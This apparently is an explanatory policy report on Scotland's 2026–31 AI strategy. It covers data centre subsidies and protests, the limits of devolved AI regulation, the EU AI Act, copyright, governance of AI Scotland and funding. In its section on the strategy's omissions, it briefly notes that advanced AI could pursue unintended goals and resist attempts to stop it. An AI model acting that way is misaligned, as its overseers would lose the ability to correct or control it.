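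The developers may get more help than they give. CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*, a briefing by a law firm, explains that from April 2027 the site could get a discount of up to £24 on each megawatt-hour it takes from the grid. If all 500 MW ran constantly on grid power, this would be worth:

4,380,000 MWh × £24 = £105 million a year

That is almost three times the average yearly payment into the community fund. The UK Government's reason for the discount is that using power north of the bottleneck saves some of the cost of switching off wind farms. If the savings are as large as the discount, other customers lose nothing. But wind farms only have to switch off at certain times, so a data centre that also got the discount on calm days could receive more than it saved.

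### What does the £15 billion in North Ayrshire cover?

According to the Scottish Government's strategy, a "£15 billion project" by the company AI Pathfinder will create an industrial park with up to 6,400 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That is about £2.3 million per GPU, far more than a GPU costs.

The £15 billion and the 6,400 GPUs belong to different stages of the project. STV News' *AI industrial park to bring £15bn investment and 'substantial' employment* reports that the company planned to spend an initial £385 million and begin with up to 6,400 GPUs. That is about £60,000 per GPU, a believable price if it includes servers, networking and a share of the building. The investment could eventually total £15 billion if the site near Irvine grew to 1 GW. Fierce Network's *AI Pathfinder announces 2GW, £15B data center investment in Scotland* describes the £15 billion as part of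 a "long-term vision".

The first phase would have needed about 13 MW, or 1.3% of the power planned for the full site, assuming its 6,400 GPUs used about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. The strategy combines the cost of the whole plan with the equipment for its first phase, and says the project "will" create the park.

The AI industrial park planned for Irvine probably won't be built, at least in this form. Its first phase was due to open in 2026, but the industry database Baxtel's *AI Pathfinder* lists the project as "in doubt", with no planning application and no work on the site. It cites a July 2026 Bloomberg article describing overgrown land up for sale, staff leaving and legal action against the company. North Ayrshire Council had called the plan "transformational" for local employment, according to BBC News' *AI industrial park in Irvine 'could bring £15bn investment'*.

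### The opposition of 2026

In May, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *Hyperscale AI data centres* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. The group wanted the pause to last while the government analysed the effect on the grid and on Scotland's 2045 net zero target, consulted on a strict definition of "green", and made environmental impact assessments compulsory. Burgess pointed out in the motion that the government had left this demand out of its Climate Change Plan, published the same month as the AI strategy.

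The national council of the SNP, Scotland's governing party, voted for a freeze on new data centres. In *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, Stan (2026) warned in July that this could delay the Lanarkshire zone and a central part of the UK's AI plans. A party vote doesn't bind ministers, and they did not impose a freeze. The Green politician Patrick Harvie wrote to First Minister John Swinney that councils said they lacked the guidance to make decisions (Scottish Greens, *Time to halt drive for hyperscale data centres*).

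The Greens then led a debate in the Scottish Parliament on 16 September, the day ministers introduced the rule on environmental assessments. In Arthur (2026), *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*, the Labour MP Scott Arthur reported that the debate resulted in a government promise of national planning guidance by the end of the year. The government also supported the principle that no one should decide on large applications until the guidance was ready.

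It was unclear how ministers would enforce that principle. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Large datacentre planning applications to face new environmental impact assessments*, describes a proposal at Glenbervie in Larbert that would be one of the largest data centres in the UK. A decision was due on 4 October. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote to the minister on 29 September (*New developments regarding hyperscale data centres*, 2026) that the pause seemed to depend on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council. The coalition also asked for written confirmation that the new rule covered existing applications. The minister had told MSPs that it did, but the direction mentioned only new ones.

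On 14 November, protesters marched down Edinburgh's Royal Mile to the Scottish Parliament. They wanted ministers to halt decisions on large AI data centres until communities had a say. Friends of the Earth Scotland, which organised the march, estimated that 6,000 people took part. Modern Scot's *6,000 March Against AI Data Centres as Scotland Still Lacks a Definition* (2026) reports that more than 80 organisations joined, including environmental charities, local campaigns and trade unions.

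Their coalition argues that developers want to build "monster data centres" and sell them to American technology companies, leaving Scots with higher energy bills and damage to water, health and nature. Vračar (2026) adds in *Scotland's Data Centre Boom* that some protesters object to links between the industry and military AI. The trade unions in the coalition backed its call for a pause, impact studies and public consultation, even though construction workers have the most to gain from the building work.

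The worry about bills is reasonable, but data centres could either raise or lower them. They can push up prices when gas is needed to meet the extra demand, and customers may share the cost of new power lines. A data centre that uses wind power that would otherwise be wasted reduces a cost that customers already pay. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's request for an independent analysis of the whole grid is therefore a good one, since assessing applications one at a time is a poor way to find out how many data centres the system can take.

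### How have ministers replied?

Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, is responsible for the planning guidance. Ten days after the march, she called the public "rightfully concerned" and said the government should listen and take its time to "get it right". She also promised to make sure that "communities that are hosting datacentres benefit", but didn't say how (O'Sullivan, 2026, *'We need to take the public with us on AI'*).

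Goodlad blamed some of the concern on misinformation. There probably is some, but the promoters of data centres have also misled people. The promise of on-site power in Lanarkshire was wrong, and the government's strategy describes a speculative £15 billion project as already under way. Correcting those claims would build more trust than further promoting the benefits of AI.

Alyn Smith, the innovation minister, has called data centres "the whisky bonds of the AI sector", according to a BBC Scotland post shared by mudseye (2026). Whisky bonds are warehouses where casks mature, so Smith presumably meant that data centres are dull buildings on which a valuable industry depends. But whisky bonds are good for Scotland because Scottish distilleries make the whisky, whereas in Lanarkshire an American company will rent the data centre and sell its computing capacity.

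### Would a pause do much harm?

The best argument against a moratorium is that investors may go elsewhere if they can't tell when it will end. A data centre built in a country with dirtier electricity would also cause more emissions than one in Scotland, even though Scotland's own carbon accounts would look better.

A short pause with a fixed end would do much less harm. If a developer has to wait eight years for a grid connection, a few months' delay in planning makes little difference to when the data centre opens. The delay matters more for projects with priority access to power. Clear rules could also help serious developers, who would know what to design for and face less competition from speculative proposals. The case for a pause until the guidance is published is strong, but the case for an indefinite freeze depends on what the grid analysis finds.

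### What will count as a "green" data centre?

Scotland's national planning framework already supports "green data centres" and claims that they will have an "overall negligible impact" on emissions. The Independent's *Government slammed for ‘shocking’ failure on hyperscale data centre emissions* (2026) reports that Kat Jones, director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, found this "pretty shocking" because the assessment did not account for hyperscale AI facilities. Without a definition of "green", it is unclear which data centres the claim covers.

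The government has promised two sets of guidance to fix this. In the strategy, it promised guidance by 2027 on "what factors are prevalent in a 'green' data centre". Taken literally, that would only describe what such data centres tend to have in common. The planning guidance it promised in September should be more useful because, according to Arthur, it will define the term and give councils a national framework for approving or rejecting applications. Councils will have to take it into account but will still judge each case. The government had not published it by 2 December.

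The definition of renewable power will matter most. Under a loose test, a data centre could run on gas-fired electricity on calm nights and still count as fully renewable if it bought enough wind farm certificates over the year. A stricter test would compare supply and demand hour by hour and count only new wind or solar farms. Very few sites could pass that today without storage or the ability to cut their use. A workable compromise would favour sites north of the grid bottleneck that bring new renewable capacity and agree to use less power when the wind drops.

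Two committees of MSPs opened inquiries into hyperscale data centres in October (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scottish Parliament committees to gather evidence on 'impacts' of hyperscale datacentres*). The Climate Action Committee has since sent ministers its first findings for use in the guidance, and plans more work in early 2027. Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres* reports concerns that developers have disclosed little about what some centres would be used for. Witnesses also warned that the company applying for permission might not be the one that runs the centre.

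*The Tory treasurer, an offshore company and Scotland's biggest data centre plan* (Dobson, 2026) reported in October that the Conservative Party's treasurer stood to benefit from the largest data centre proposal in Scotland. Developers often sell sites once they have planning permission, and a buyer may feel no duty to keep the seller's promises to the community. Councils can write some commitments, such as connecting to a heating network, into legal agreements that bind later owners. Community funds are usually voluntary, so residents would need a separate contract that also binds whoever buys the site.

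## How much of AI can Scotland regulate?

The Scottish Parliament can regulate how Scotland's hospitals, schools, councils and police use AI. It has little power over the AI that companies build and sell, because Westminster controls product safety, data protection, copyright and most employment and equality law. The strategy therefore depends on persuading the UK Government to legislate, and in late 2026 UK ministers were in no hurry to pass a general AI law.

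### Is AI a reserved matter?

MSPs can legislate on AI as long as the law isn't really about a matter reserved under the Scotland Act 1998, an arrangement the Scottish Parliament (2026) calls a "reserved powers model". The Act's list of reserved matters does not mention AI. Courts decide what a law is really about by looking at its purpose, taking its effects into account. Scottish ministers have sometimes spoken as if Scotland could not regulate AI at all. In 2023 Lochhead called for a summit of the UK's four nations on AI, and FutureScot reported him saying that the Scottish Parliament had no jurisdiction over its regulation.

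Some imaginary laws show roughly where the line falls:

| Proposed law | Could the Scottish Parliament pass it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must test chatbots before offering them to the public | Almost certainly not | Consumer protection, product safety and internet services are reserved |
| Employers must consult staff before monitoring them with AI | No | Employment rights are reserved |
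| Children's hearings may not use AI to make decisions | Yes | The hearings system is devolved |
| Councils must publish a list of their AI systems | Yes | Access to information held by Scottish public bodies is devolved |
| Health boards must check AI tools for bias before using them | Probably | Scotland can add equality duties for its own public bodies |
| Police need independent approval to use live facial recognition | Probably | Policing is devolved, but data protection is not |

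Equality law is generally reserved to Westminster, but an exception lets the Scottish Parliament place extra requirements on Scottish public bodies, provided it leaves the UK's Equality Act 2010 unchanged. MSPs could use this exception to make health boards, councils and colleges test AI tools for bias across different groups of people and publish the results.

The Scottish Parliament could probably also regulate how the police use AI. There is a precedent in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, which set up an independent commissioner and a legal code of practice for how the police use fingerprints, DNA and facial images. This is not certain, because UK law officers can ask the Supreme Court to rule on whether a Scottish bill is within the Parliament's powers before it becomes law.

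The UK Parliament can also legislate on devolved matters, though by convention it does not normally do so without the Scottish Parliament's consent. A UK AI law that set rules for Scottish hospitals or schools would usually need MSPs' agreement.

### Which rules apply in a Scottish hospital?

In 2024 NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde was testing qXR, software that reads chest X-rays and helps doctors decide which patients to see first, with a focus on lung cancer. *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare in Scotland* (Heikkinen, 2024), a briefing for MSPs, reports that the Scottish Government and the software's maker, Qure.ai, each paid half the cost.

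A tool like this must meet UK medical device rules before a hospital can use it routinely. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these rules across the UK. When Heikkinen was writing, the UK also accepted devices approved under EU rules, and was due to do so until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type of device. A Glasgow hospital can therefore use a device approved to EU standards, but only because UK ministers allow it. The Scottish Government's policy of keeping up with EU law applies only in devolved areas, which do not include medical devices.

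UK law also governs how the patient's X-ray is handled, because data protection is reserved. It governs the professional standards of the doctor who reads the X-ray too. The health board decides whether to buy the software, which patients' images the software reads, and whether a doctor checks the images it marks as clear. Scottish ministers can instruct the board on all three decisions.

If the software missed a tumour, the patient could sue the health board for negligence under Scots law, which is devolved. A claim that the software was defective would come under product liability law, which is reserved. Heikkinen lists unclear legal liability among the problems with AI in healthcare. The board and the company could easily blame each other.

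Steel, in *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, calls Scotland's position a "governance gap" because the Scottish Government has to deliver good healthcare but can't regulate the technology used in it. The gap is fairly narrow in hospitals, because the NHS is by far the largest buyer of medical software in Scotland and companies that want its business have to accept its terms. A health board could insist on seeing error rates for Scottish patients, even if UK law didn't require the company to measure them. The Scottish Government can't set terms in this way when a private employer buys software to sort job applications.

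### AI as evidence in court

The Scottish courts are another devolved area where AI could do serious harm. *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31* (Gibson, Macfie and Tariq, 2026), an article by three students on a legal summer programme, draws a lesson from the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Scotland's prosecutors are independent of the Post Office and knew of concerns about Horizon by 2013, but for years they relied on the Post Office's assurances.

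UK law now gives people the right to information and a human review when a computer makes a significant decision about them. As Gibson and colleagues point out, it is unclear how much reviewing the human has to do, and the right does not make the system more reliable. The Scottish Parliament could address reliability, at least in criminal trials, by requiring prosecutors who rely on AI evidence to obtain the system's error records and give them to the defence. The strategy does not discuss this, although its promised review of devolved areas could.

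### What the strategy promises

The Scottish Government makes four promises on regulation, all with a deadline of 2027:

| Promise | Who can deliver it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Press the UK Government to put the OECD's AI principles into law | The Scottish Government can ask, but only the UK Parliament can do it for the whole economy | UK ministers had set no date for an AI bill by December 2026 |
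| Review whether devolved areas need extra safeguards for particular sectors | Scottish Government | Due by 2027 |
| Use that review to show closer alignment with the EU's AI Act | Scottish Government, in devolved areas | Due by 2027, within the review |
| Publish a report on whether Scotland needs AI regulation, and how far it should go | Scottish Government | Due by 2027 |

The review and the report overlap so much that one document could fulfil both promises. Neither promise commits ministers to pass a law, even if the review finds that one is needed. Steel writes that Scotland is already choosing to align with parts of the EU Act, such as its list of high-risk sectors, but the strategy commits ministers only to looking for chances to do so.

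### What would the OECD principles do in law?

Existing UK law already covers parts of the five principles that the Scottish Government took from the OECD in 2021:

- *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* Hardly any existing law requires AI to serve these aims, and a court would struggle to decide whether a particular product contributed to inclusive growth.
- *Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.* The Human Rights Act, equality law and data protection law already cover much of this.
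- *Transparency and explainability.* Data protection law helps when a system uses someone's personal data, and much less when it doesn't.
- *Robustness, security and safety.* Medical devices, cars and toys have strict safety rules, but an office chatbot has few.
- *Accountability.* The law is patchy here, as the hospital example shows.

Parliament could put these principles into law in two very different ways. It could tell existing regulators to take account of them. Companies would notice little at first, although campaigners could take a regulator to court for ignoring the principles. Parliament could instead place duties directly on companies and fine those that break them. That would fill more of the gaps, but someone would first have to turn terms like "well-being" into rules specific enough for a company to follow.

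In its action plan, the Scottish Government asks for the principles to have "a statutory footing", but in the accompanying text it suggests that a mention in UK guidance would also help. It doesn't say which it wants. Guidance would be much easier to get but would change much less.

Scottish ministers could give the principles some force without Westminster by writing them into public contracts. A supplier that promised to explain its system's results and then refused would be in breach of contract. Steel sees purchasing and transparency as Scotland's main tools for governing AI and describes them as softer than regulation. They are softer for the economy as a whole, but a company with a large NHS contract may worry more about losing it than about a small fine.

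### Why does EU law matter to a Scottish company?

The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI in the EU or if customers there use their AI's output. The Act bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone.

Gigged.AI, a Glasgow company featured in the strategy, helps large organisations find technology contractors by scoring how well each person matches a project and giving reasons for the score. The EU's AI Act treats software for choosing workers, including self-employed people, as high-risk. If a client in Dublin used Gigged.AI's scores to pick contractors, the company would probably have to manage the risk of unfair results, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and register it with the EU. The reasons it already gives for each match would help it meet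 some of these requirements.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, gives the company more time than it expected to prepare for the high-risk duties. For uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a lift, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

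The Scottish Government explains how the EU Act goes further than UK rules by highlighting the duties on general-purpose models, including those that pose "systemic risk". These duties are the least relevant part of the Act for Scottish companies, since none is likely to build a model that large. The Act's rules for high-risk uses will matter much more to companies that make software for employers, banks and hospitals.

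### Who carries the heavier burden of proof?

The Scottish Government argues, without giving evidence, that companies from a country without an AI law are at a disadvantage when they deal with a country that has one. It says they bear "the heavier burden of compliance" because they have to prove that they meet the rules, rather than just say that they do.

The EU Act mostly contradicts the claim. Gigged.AI and a rival in Paris would need the same paperwork to serve the same client in Dublin. For recruitment software, both could check their own compliance and sign a declaration, without an outside inspector. The Scottish company's main extra duty would be to appoint a representative in the EU. EU duties depend on where a company sells, so one that sells only in Scotland would have none.

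The government's argument has some merit, though. A company in Paris has to learn the rules to sell at home, so selling in Dublin takes little extra work. A Scottish company has to learn them just to sell in the EU, and it has fewer local advisers who know the Act. If the UK had the same rules, exporters would find it easier to get help.

But every company that doesn't export would then have to follow the rules too. Suppose 100 Scottish companies make high-risk AI, 20 of them sell to the EU, and compliance costs £40,000 each. These numbers are invented, but they show how the costs would compare:

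| UK law | Companies paying | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI law | 20 exporters, for EU rules | £0.8 million |
| Same rules as the EU, with one set of checks accepted by both | All 100, once | £4 million |
| Different rules that cost the same | All 100, plus 20 exporters a second time | £4.8 million |

Even the £4 million figure depends on the EU accepting checks done under UK law, which it would not have to do. The worst result for exporters is a UK law that differs from the EU's, and a law based on the OECD principles could do so. The Scottish Government also wants the UK law to allow alignment with the EU, which would reduce the problem if the law were drafted carefully.

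Saving companies money is therefore a poor reason for a UK AI law. A better one is to protect people whom existing law doesn't protect well, such as a jobseeker whose application a faulty system rejects. That protection could easily be worth £4 million, but the government should argue for it directly.

### Will the UK pass an AI law?

The UK Government says it could legislate on AI but has not said when. In October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

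Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he wants common international principles before a UK AI bill. The UK will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. The compact would cover human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent testing, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. These overlap with the OECD principles, so Scottish ministers may find it easier to influence the compact than to get a separate law.

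In September, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties that depend on how risky a system is. This is close to the EU's approach and to what the Scottish Government wants. In its reply on 20 November, the UK Government stressed the role of existing regulators.

The UK Government may gain a narrower power sooner. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham accepts that the bill does not deal with AI's wider problems. The bill would do little for a jobseeker or a patient in Scotland who wanted to challenge a decision.

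### The case for lighter rules

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, told the BBC in December that a UK-only law could cut Britain off from the newest AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The worry is reasonable for rules on the most advanced models, because the UK is a small share of the world market and a company could decide that complying wasn't worth the extra work. Scottish businesses would then lack tools that their competitors had.

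The risk that AI companies would leave is a much weaker argument against rules for the organisations that use AI. If Parliament required employers to let a person review automated job rejections, an American company that makes AI models would have no reason to leave. The big AI companies also still sell in the EU, where the law is stricter.

Supporters of lighter rules can also point to the EU, which passed its law in 2024 but had to postpone the high-risk duties before they began. AI changes quickly, and a detailed law can be out of date by the time it applies. Small companies also find compliance harder than large ones, because they spread the cost over fewer sales. These are good reasons to write a short law and review it often, but they don't show that existing law is enough.

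### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with particular rules relaxed, and the regulator learns whether those rules were needed. The Financial Conduct Authority already runs one for finance. When the strategy came out, the UK Government had proposed an AI Growth Lab that would do the same across the economy, but had not yet set it up.

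The Scottish Government says it will work with these schemes and innovate "where appropriate", but names no sector or date. It can't change financial rules, which are reserved, but has more freedom in areas such as planning. For example, one council could run a six-month trial in which AI decides applications for small house extensions. Officers would check every decision, and applicants could ask for a person to reconsider their application from the start. The council could then compare its errors and waiting times with those of a similar council.

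The UK Government would normally need Scottish cooperation to relax devolved rules for a sandbox trial. Scottish ministers could also run a trial themselves, though they might need MSPs to change the law first. Since the people in a sandbox are real applicants or patients, they should be able to opt out, and to get compensation if something goes wrong.

### Copyright and the creative industries

Musicians, writers and artists are in a weaker position than most, because intellectual property is almost entirely reserved. Their main complaint is that companies train AI on their work without asking or paying. The UK Government once proposed to allow this unless the owner opted out, but Gibson and colleagues report that both the creative industries and AI developers rejected the idea. In March 2026 the government said it had "no preferred option" and would wait for more information before legislating.

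The courts have not settled the question either. In the UK, the photo agency Getty Images failed to show that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an illegal copy of its pictures. A German court found that OpenAI's models had infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. A songwriter in Dundee might therefore have a stronger case in Germany than at home, depending on what the AI did with the songs.

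Gibson and colleagues argue that creators can't enforce their rights unless they know whether a company has used their work. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. If the Scottish Government brought UK law closer to the EU's, a similar requirement could be one of the most useful results for Scottish artists.

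The strategy says that protecting creators' rights is "essential", but none of its first-year actions mentions copyright. Besides lobbying UK ministers, the Scottish Government could do a little on its own, such as requiring public bodies to ask AI suppliers where their training material came from.

### The seven risks

The strategy ends with a table of "key risks identified so far" and the measures meant to reduce them. The table covers privacy, jobs, the environment, renewable energy capacity, gender inequality, a shortage of computing infrastructure, and disruption to particular sectors. The Scottish Government admits it doesn't yet know all the risks, and promises to assess the effects of individual policies as it develops them.

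The table is of little practical use. It leaves out how likely or serious each risk is, who is responsible for it, and how to tell whether a measure has worked. Many of the measures describe the problem as already solved. For gender inequality, for example, the measure is "impacts are identified and mitigated", with no explanation of how. The table has no entry for bias by race, disability or age, although AI systems can treat people unfairly on any of these grounds.

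Some of the table's reasoning is wrong. According to the table, renewable power will improve data centres' energy efficiency, but changing the source of the power doesn't reduce how much a data centre uses. On jobs, the table relies on "accessible reskilling", but the action plan offers little of this to people who need a new occupation. The infrastructure entry describes the risk of having too little AI capacity, which fits better in the case for growth.

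The strategy's biggest omission is the danger from the most advanced AI systems. Criminals or terrorists could use them to attack computer networks or help make biological weapons, and a system could also pursue goals its developers didn't intend and resist their attempts to stop it. The Green MSP Patrick Harvie raised "catastrophic risks" in the Scottish Parliament while ministers were preparing the strategy, and FutureScot reported that Lochhead promised to take concerns about risk into account. The strategy celebrates Geoffrey Hinton, who studied for his doctorate in Edinburgh, as one of Scotland's AI pioneers, but doesn't mention that he left Google in 2023 and has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

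Ministers could reply that national security is reserved and that UK bodies do this work. The AI Security Institute, with more than a hundred technical experts, tests advanced models and studies how they behave. The National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations defend against cyber attacks. Burnham is also to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. It would make no sense for Scotland to build its own version of the institute.

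But Scottish public services would have to deal with the consequences of an attack. In 2024 criminals stole patient records from NHS Dumfries and Galloway and published them online, with no known help from AI. More capable systems could make attacks like that easier to carry out and more frequent. The risk table could at least have named the UK bodies responsible and set out how Scottish hospitals and councils would receive warnings and keep working if their computers failed.

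## Who is in charge, who pays, and how will success be judged?

Alyn Smith, the innovation minister, has been responsible for the AI strategy since September 2026, and a programme called AI Scotland is supposed to deliver it. Smith inherited a plan with no budget for its new actions and no numerical targets for 2031. By early December, the government did not appear to have announced any members of the independent board that should be checking AI Scotland's work.

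### What is AI Scotland?

The Scottish Government leads AI Scotland, a partnership that includes The Data Lab, the three enterprise agencies and ScotlandIS, which represents digital technology companies. When ministers announced the programme in May 2025, they called it a partnership of "business, academia, agencies and government", according to FutureScot's *National Robotarium stands ready to support new AI Scotland programme*. The National Robotarium, a robotics centre at Heriot-Watt University, offered to be a key delivery partner, but the strategy doesn't name it as one.

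AI Scotland appears to have no legal identity. Its contact address is a government email account, and ministers have yet to choose its long-term form. A programme without a legal identity can't employ people, sign contracts or hold a bank account, so the partners have to do these things for it. For example, Highlands and Islands Enterprise provides AI Scotland workshops to firms in Inverness, as O'Sullivan reported in September.

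This was a quick way to start, because the partners already had staff and contacts. It also makes AI Scotland's contribution hard to see, because Highlands and Islands Enterprise could have run the same workshops under its own name. A central programme is useful if it stops six organisations from each writing the same course, or moves money from a scheme that isn't working to one that is. The government hasn't said whether AI Scotland has the authority to move money between schemes.

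### A cluster organisation or a non-profit company?

The government is considering two long-term models for AI Scotland, a cluster management organisation and a non-profit company. It does not explain either model in the strategy.

A cluster management organisation serves a group of related companies, universities and public bodies. It introduces members to one another, organises joint bids for funding and speaks for the industry. In his letter to MSPs, Lochhead gave FinTech Scotland and Technology Scotland as existing examples. "Non-profit company" describes a legal form, in which any surplus stays in the company. The two can overlap, since a cluster organisation can also be a non-profit company. The real choice is about who would control AI Scotland and whom it would serve. Bodies of each kind usually work like this:

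| | Cluster management organisation | Non-profit company set up by ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A board drawn largely from industry and universities | Whoever the company's rules name as its members, possibly ministers alone |
| Funding | Membership fees, sponsorship and public grants | Mainly public grants, with some income from contracts |
| Whom it serves | Its members first | Whoever its founding purposes name |
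| Main weakness | It may neglect people outside the cluster | It depends on ministers' continued support |

Fees alone could not pay for AI Scotland's current work. If all 296 organisations that the government counts as AI-focused paid £1,000 a year, they would raise £296,000, about a sixth of the cost of the current adoption programme for small firms. Taxpayers would have to fund most of the work under either model.

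A cluster organisation would be a good way to help AI companies find customers and investors, but a poor choice for the rest of AI Scotland's job, which includes advising hotels and builders and making sure its programmes are ethical. A hotel owner might need to hear that a product isn't worth buying, and that would be awkward advice for a body to give if the product's makers pay it to represent them.

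A company under ministers' control could more easily serve everyone. But official statisticians would probably count it as part of the public sector, so its spending would come out of the government's budget and it would have to follow public pay rules, which could make it difficult to hire AI specialists. An industry-led body would have more freedom over pay, but the public would have fewer rights to information about it. Scotland's freedom of information law covers companies that ministers wholly own, but doesn't automatically cover a private body that receives grants. Ministers could fix this by making openness a condition of the grant.

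ScotlandIS, one of AI Scotland's partners, may also have a conflict of interest. DIGIT's *ScotlandIS Appoints Prof Gordon Morison as New Chair* (2026) describes it as the "management organisation" for the digital technology industry, so it already does a similar job to the one under consideration. ScotlandIS might be well qualified to take on more of that job, but for the same reason it shouldn't have much say in choosing the model.

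Ministers should compare both options with leaving AI Scotland as it is. A new company needs directors, accounts, premises and a chief executive, which would use up a large share of a budget of one or two million pounds. A new company would make more sense if the government intended to spend several times that amount.

### The missing board and champions

The Expert Advisory Board is to evaluate AI Scotland's activities, give strategic advice and guide the design of future programmes. In the strategy's first year, it should also advise on the business case for AI Scotland's future. Under the action plan, the board is responsible for keeping AI Scotland's programmes "trusted, ethical, inclusive and values‑led".

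As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have named any board members or AI Industry Champions. It has until the end of March 2027 to appoint them. The strategy doesn't set out how the government will choose them, how long they will serve or whether the posts will be open to applications.

The election explains only part of the delay. The previous AI strategy also came out in March of an election year, 2021, and the government named the group that would lead its delivery about three months later. Holyrood's *Leadership team appointed to deliver Scotland's artificial intelligence strategy* names the chair as Gillian Docherty, then chief executive of The Data Lab, which helped to run that strategy. An insider was a reasonable choice to chair a group that led the work, but would not be for a board meant to judge the work independently.

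The longer the government waits, the less the board can do in its first year. Members appointed in January would have less than three months to advise on the business case, probably after officials had written most of it. They would also have to evaluate a year of activity, most of which they had not seen.

Under the strategy, the champions will both report to the board and sit on it. A champion for life sciences could ask AI Scotland for a new programme, help design it as a board member and then help decide whether it had worked. The board could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping champions out of decisions about their own sectors and paying outside researchers to evaluate the programmes.

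Its planned membership is also narrow for a body with ethical duties. The government mentions champions, business leaders and technical experts, but not trade unions, patients' groups or specialists in ethics, though it could still appoint them.

Ministers also get expert advice from the Scottish Technology Council. It helps to shape policy, links businesses with the government and promotes Scottish technology companies abroad, according to the Scottish Government's *New Scottish Technology Council*. Some of its members guided the writing of the AI strategy. They know the subject well, but they are not the right people to evaluate the strategy because they helped to write it and their council promotes the industry.

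### Which ministers are responsible?

Three ministers have held the AI brief in 2026. Lochhead had it until the election on 7 May. It then went to Ben Macpherson, whom the Scottish Government's *Ben Macpherson MSP* lists as innovation minister from that month. He resigned in late August, within a fortnight of opening the second adoption programme for small firms. The First Minister announced Smith as his successor on 2 September. Smith has a link to the strategy's origins through Lochhead, whom he advised in the early 2000s.

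After the election, responsibility for AI also moved from the economy portfolio to education. Forbes, who launched the strategy with Lochhead, was both Deputy First Minister and economy secretary. Smith is a junior minister who supports the Cabinet Secretary for Education, Culture and Gaelic. The Scottish Government's *Minister for Innovation, Technology and Tertiary Education* lists 23 responsibilities for him, from student support to UNESCO World Heritage, with "artificial intelligence policy and strategy" 21st. AI moved to education before Smith was appointed, since CDI's *New ministerial appointment highlights Scotland's careers, skills and innovation priorities* also includes it in Macpherson's brief.

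Other parts of the strategy depend on ministers outside education:

| Subject | Minister | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, universities and skills | Alyn Smith | Supports the education secretary |
| Planning guidance for data centres | Hannah Mary Goodlad | Supports the secretaries for finance and public service reform |
| Public service reform, including AI inside government | Ivan McKee | Cabinet secretary |
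| Energy | Stephen Gethins | Reports directly to the First Minister |
| The economy | Stephen Flynn | Cabinet secretary |

The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers appointed* gives the positions of Goodlad and Gethins, and its *Cabinet Secretary for Public Service Reform* gives McKee's. McKee's responsibility for AI inside government is inferred from Lochhead's letter, which placed the team that builds these tools within the public service reform programme.

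Some division of responsibility is unavoidable, because AI affects nearly everything the government does. It also makes sense to place much of the strategy under Education. Smith oversees university research and Skills Development Scotland, the national skills agency, so he is well placed to set up the Future Jobs Panel and help universities turn research into companies.

The key action on green data centres and the Lanarkshire growth zone attracts most of the public attention, but he is less well placed to deliver it because planning, energy and the economy belong to other ministers. If the planning guidance is late and an investor leaves, each minister could fairly blame another. The usual remedy is a group of ministers that meets regularly with a single chair. If such a group exists for AI, it should publish its membership.

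### What the new government plans

Ministers have kept the strategy since the election. They paid for a second year of the adoption programme, the enterprise agencies are using the AI Scotland name, and Smith's official duties include AI strategy. O'Sullivan reported that Goodlad told a conference in November, "We will do AI, but we will do it in our way".

The Scottish Government published its wider plans, the *Programme for Government 2026 to 2031* (2026), the day before it announced Smith's appointment. The programme's four priorities are ending child poverty, growing the economy, tackling the climate emergency and providing good, sustainable public services. The AI strategy covers the same five years and could serve at least two of these priorities, but AI will have to compete with all four for money.

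One of the programme's commitments, a new national skills plan, overlaps with the work of the Future Jobs Panel. If ministers write the plan before they appoint the panel, they will have to revise it later or do without the panel's advice.

Stephen Boyd, director of the think tank IPPR Scotland, welcomed some of the programme's priorities but thought it lacked a credible plan for carrying them out. He was talking about the whole programme, particularly proposals to merge public bodies, including health boards. Mergers could make AI easier to spread in the long run, since fewer boards would mean fewer separate computer systems, but in the short run the mergers would occupy the managers and technical staff who would have to introduce it.

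Since the election, opposition pressure has been most visible on data centres, where the Greens want a halt to the largest projects. The main alternative to the government's approach to funding came before the election, when the cross-party Economy and Fair Work Committee asked for sustained investment over several years.

### How much money is there?

The strategy contains no budget. The one clear allocation for 2026–27 is £1.8 million for the adoption programme, about 33p for each person in Scotland. That is less than £3 of every £100,000 in the Scottish Government's annual budget of more than £60 billion.

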